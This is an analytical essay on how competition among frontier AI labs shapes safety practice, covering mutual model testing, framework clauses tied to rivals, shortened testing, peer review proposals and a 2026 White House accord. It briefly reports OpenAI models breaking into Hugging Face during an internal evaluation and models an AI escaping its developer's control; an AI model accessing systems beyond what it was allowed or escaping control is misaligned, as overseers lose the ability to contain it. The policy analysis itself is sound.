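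Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is better evidence that caution and commercial success can go together. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that the company at first refused to release Mythos to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to Musk himself, Anthropic was still ahead in July. But holding back a finished model is a limited restraint, because the developer can still use it internally and keep working on the next one.

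### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, though no law required them to. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company gave the other access with some safeguards switched off, and both published their results on August 27.

Anthropic reported that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with plans such as making drugs or biological weapons much more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in its tests for invented facts, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models against jailbreaks.

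A company that compares its own product with a rival's has a reason to make the rival look bad. These results are more believable than most such comparisons because each company published some that favored the other. Competitors are also unusually well qualified to test each other's models, since few other organizations have people who train frontier models and know how they go wrong.

But every model in the exercise was already on sale, so the tests could not prevent a dangerous release. Either company could also have refused to take part, and a company might refuse a rival's testing when it is most needed. Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. The exercise is also better evidence for cooperation between competitors than for competition,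 because there is no sign that either company took part to win customers.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks have also spread the less reassuring idea that a developer may lower its safeguards if a rival does without them. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 framework that if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It promised to acknowledge the overall danger in that case and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025 Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether" other organizations adopted similar ones.

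OpenAI followed in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

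The reasoning behind these clauses makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If a rival already sells a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, ChatGPT's refusal to explain it achieves little, because a terrorist can use the rival's model instead. The reasoning fails for an AI that escapes its developer's control. Suppose a rival's AI has a 10 percent chance of escaping, and OpenAI's has no chance with safeguards and a 10 percent chance without them. If OpenAI dropped its safeguards, the chance of at least one escape would rise from 10 to 19 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

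A developer's promise to stay stricter than a rival provides limited protection. If every developer makes this promise but stays only slightly stricter than the least careful one, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. In 2023 it had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, but the third version of its policy dropped the promise to pause alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do together. Although Anthropic committed itself to less restraint, it became more candid about danger by promising to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

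The clauses show that three leading developers, including the one that hoped to start a race to the top, expected a careless rival to affect how careful they could be. They don't prove that any company has become less careful, because a developer can reserve the right to lower its safeguards and never use that right.

### Less time to test

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release, while one person testing o3 had less than a week. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. That may be partly true, because a program can quickly repeat tests that would take people weeks. But automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that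 testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

On September 29, 2026, *The New York Times* described company emails in which, months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI executives called for faster testing. The tests then went ahead without adequate security checks, according to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that the executives had dismissed warnings from their own staff.

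Neither report proves that OpenAI would have tested for longer without rivals, since a monopolist can also rush its testing. But OpenAI clearly faced competitive pressure. In the month before the break-in became public, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each released a new model.

Rivals can also undercut a company that refuses to sell on certain terms. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic because the company wanted to restrict uses of its AI such as mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that other developers then accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had rejected. This was an unusually clear test of whether rivals copy a restraint that costs money, and they took the business instead. People who think an elected government should decide how its armed forces use AI may not regard this as a loss for safety.

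### Rivals as inspectors

A proposal Musk made in July 2026 would turn something like the 2025 exercise into a regular practice. He told *The Economist* that the leading companies should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. They would also give one another a week or two of access to new models before release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". He said this should start "immediately". The government would step in only if a company had flagged a problem and the developer was not working on it.

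The plan would fill a gap. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not show one another their unreleased models. xAI was not a member when Musk made the proposal, though joining would have been an easy first step.

Competitors would have mixed motives as inspectors. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious fault, and a rival catches 80 percent of the faulty models. The rival also raises false alarms about 30 percent of the sound ones, to slow its competitor down. Out of 100 models, it would flag 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so about three-quarters of its warnings would be false. Its approval would be more useful, and fairly convincing because the rival gains by finding faults. Only 2 of the 65 models it cleared, about 3 percent, would be faulty.

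The reviewers might also go easy on one another, because each will later need approval for its own models. Suppose the rival reported only 1 of the 8 faults it found and raised no false alarms. It would clear 99 models, 9 of them faulty, so its approval would mean almost nothing. A good system would therefore require reviewers to support each warning with a test that others can repeat, and would penalize them for failing to report faults they had found.

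A more basic problem is that a review of only finished models misses the dangers of building and testing them, which grow as AI agents do more of the work inside a lab. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a review shortly before release could have come too late to prevent it. Musk recorded the interview before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so he can't be blamed for not addressing it.

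Musk wants the government to be a last resort because he doubts that an official without deep technical knowledge can tell whether a model is fit for release. That seems to leave the hardest cases, in which two expert companies disagree, to the people he considers least able to judge them. He could answer that judging a dispute is easier than finding the problem, which is also the hope behind AI debate. Even so, the government would need some experts of its own and the power to delay a release.

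Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, federal agencies can examine the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developers agree, according to Newsday (2026). The process is also confidential. In September, a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

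Regular meetings between competitors can also break competition law. Companies that examine one another's unreleased products learn commercially sensitive information, and an agreement to hold back a model could amount to an illegal limit on output. Gan points out that the Justice Department applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and work on standards, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A narrow agreement on safety tests would have a better chance under that rule than a broad one on release dates.

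The current administration may not be eager to bring an antitrust case. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, an economic official at the White House, warned antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI and said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But he praised the labs for constantly overtaking one another, so his reasoning gives little support to an agreement among them to slow down.

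### The calls to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of improving AI. The signers know more than most people about how their employers make decisions, and since they appealed to a government, they presumably did not expect the companies to slow down unilaterally.

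By September, Amodei had come to a similar view. Over the preceding months, he had concluded that research on risks was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so the research could keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favorably. Amodei's view was a significant concession, because he had spent five years trying to make companies compete on safety and still thought the industry was moving too fast. He could fairly reply that the race to the top had produced the tests and policies that any law would build on.

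In November, Amodei set out what such a law should contain in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their labs. The government could block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

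David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Critics who want more regulation also worry about letting AI companies control it. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he notes that Anthropic is winning that race and objects to letting the industry police itself. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks that Trump is wrong to see no need for regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework on June 2. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that blueprint provision by provision.

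Only some rules favor the leading companies. If a required audit cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 20 percent from one that earns $100 million. A large company could welcome such a rule because it keeps small rivals out.

A waiting period is different because it affects the leader first. If Anthropic had to wait three months while its rivals kept working, it could lose three months of its lead. In Gan's model, that would lower its odds of beating each rival by about a fifth. But if every developer had to wait equally long after reaching the same level, Anthropic would keep its lead. Whether Amodei's proposal would hurt his company therefore depends on details that legislators would have to settle.

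### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration chose self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

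1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
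4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The wording comes from Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

These are sensible precautions. If OpenAI's executives did dismiss warnings from their staff, a board committee that heard directly from the internal team and the auditor could have overruled them. The accord also applies to xAI, which the Future of Life Institute had given a D for safety less than a year earlier. If all the signatories keep their word, the least careful will have to improve the most.

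The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them might face a claim that it had deceived its customers. But a court would struggle to decide whether its controls were "robust", the word that the signatories chose. Each company also picks its own auditor. As Gan notes, the accord does not require anyone to publish the results. Customers and investors therefore can't compare the companies and reward the safest, so the accord does little to encourage a race to the top.

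The accord also sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much from arriving early. Audits could lower the risk, though, by making labs take more precautions. Suppose audits led all three labs in Gan's model to double the share of computing power they devote to safety, from 5 to 10 percent. They would respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 59 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 67.5 percent. The same doubling under a common rule would leave a risk of 5 percent. The model can't show whether the audits would be any good.

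Opinions differ on how much the accord achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg, who both signed it, called it "a start". Sacks, who did not sign it, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks that only liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" can reduce the risks.

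The companies did write that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. That would add penalties, but each company could still choose how fast to develop AI.

### What a common rule would add

A law requiring the same safeguards of every developer would remove the reason for the clauses about rivals in the safety frameworks. No developer could cite a careless competitor as a reason to relax its own safeguards, at least in countries that enforced the law.

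A mild rule might achieve little. In Gan's model, if all three labs cut capability research from 50 to 25 percent of their computing power, they would finish about four months later and the risk would fall from 75 to 66 percent. That is only slightly better than doubling safety spending in an unrestricted race. Nobody in the industry has proposed anything close to the near-halt that cuts the risk to 6 percent in the model. A wait of 60 to 90 days between AI models could add up over several generations, but companies might also use the time to prepare a bigger jump.

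Somebody would also have to enforce the rule, because a lab that secretly broke it would get ahead of rivals that followed it. Evaluators inside the labs, as Amodei proposes, would make secret work harder. But they would also give the government more control over AI, and a president could use it to block training at a company he disliked.

Foreign competition is another common worry, because an American rule would not bind Chinese developers. If they carried on at full speed, a long enough delay in the US would let them catch up. American companies therefore have a reason to prefer an international agreement, but governments have a reason to distrust one they can't verify.

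Delay also harms people who need the benefits of AI. Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying such cures by four months would lead to many deaths, so a common rule is worth having only if it prevents something worse.

Congress has not decided on AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological progress had made an earlier House report on the subject obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball. Trump still opposes new federal legislation on AI safety.
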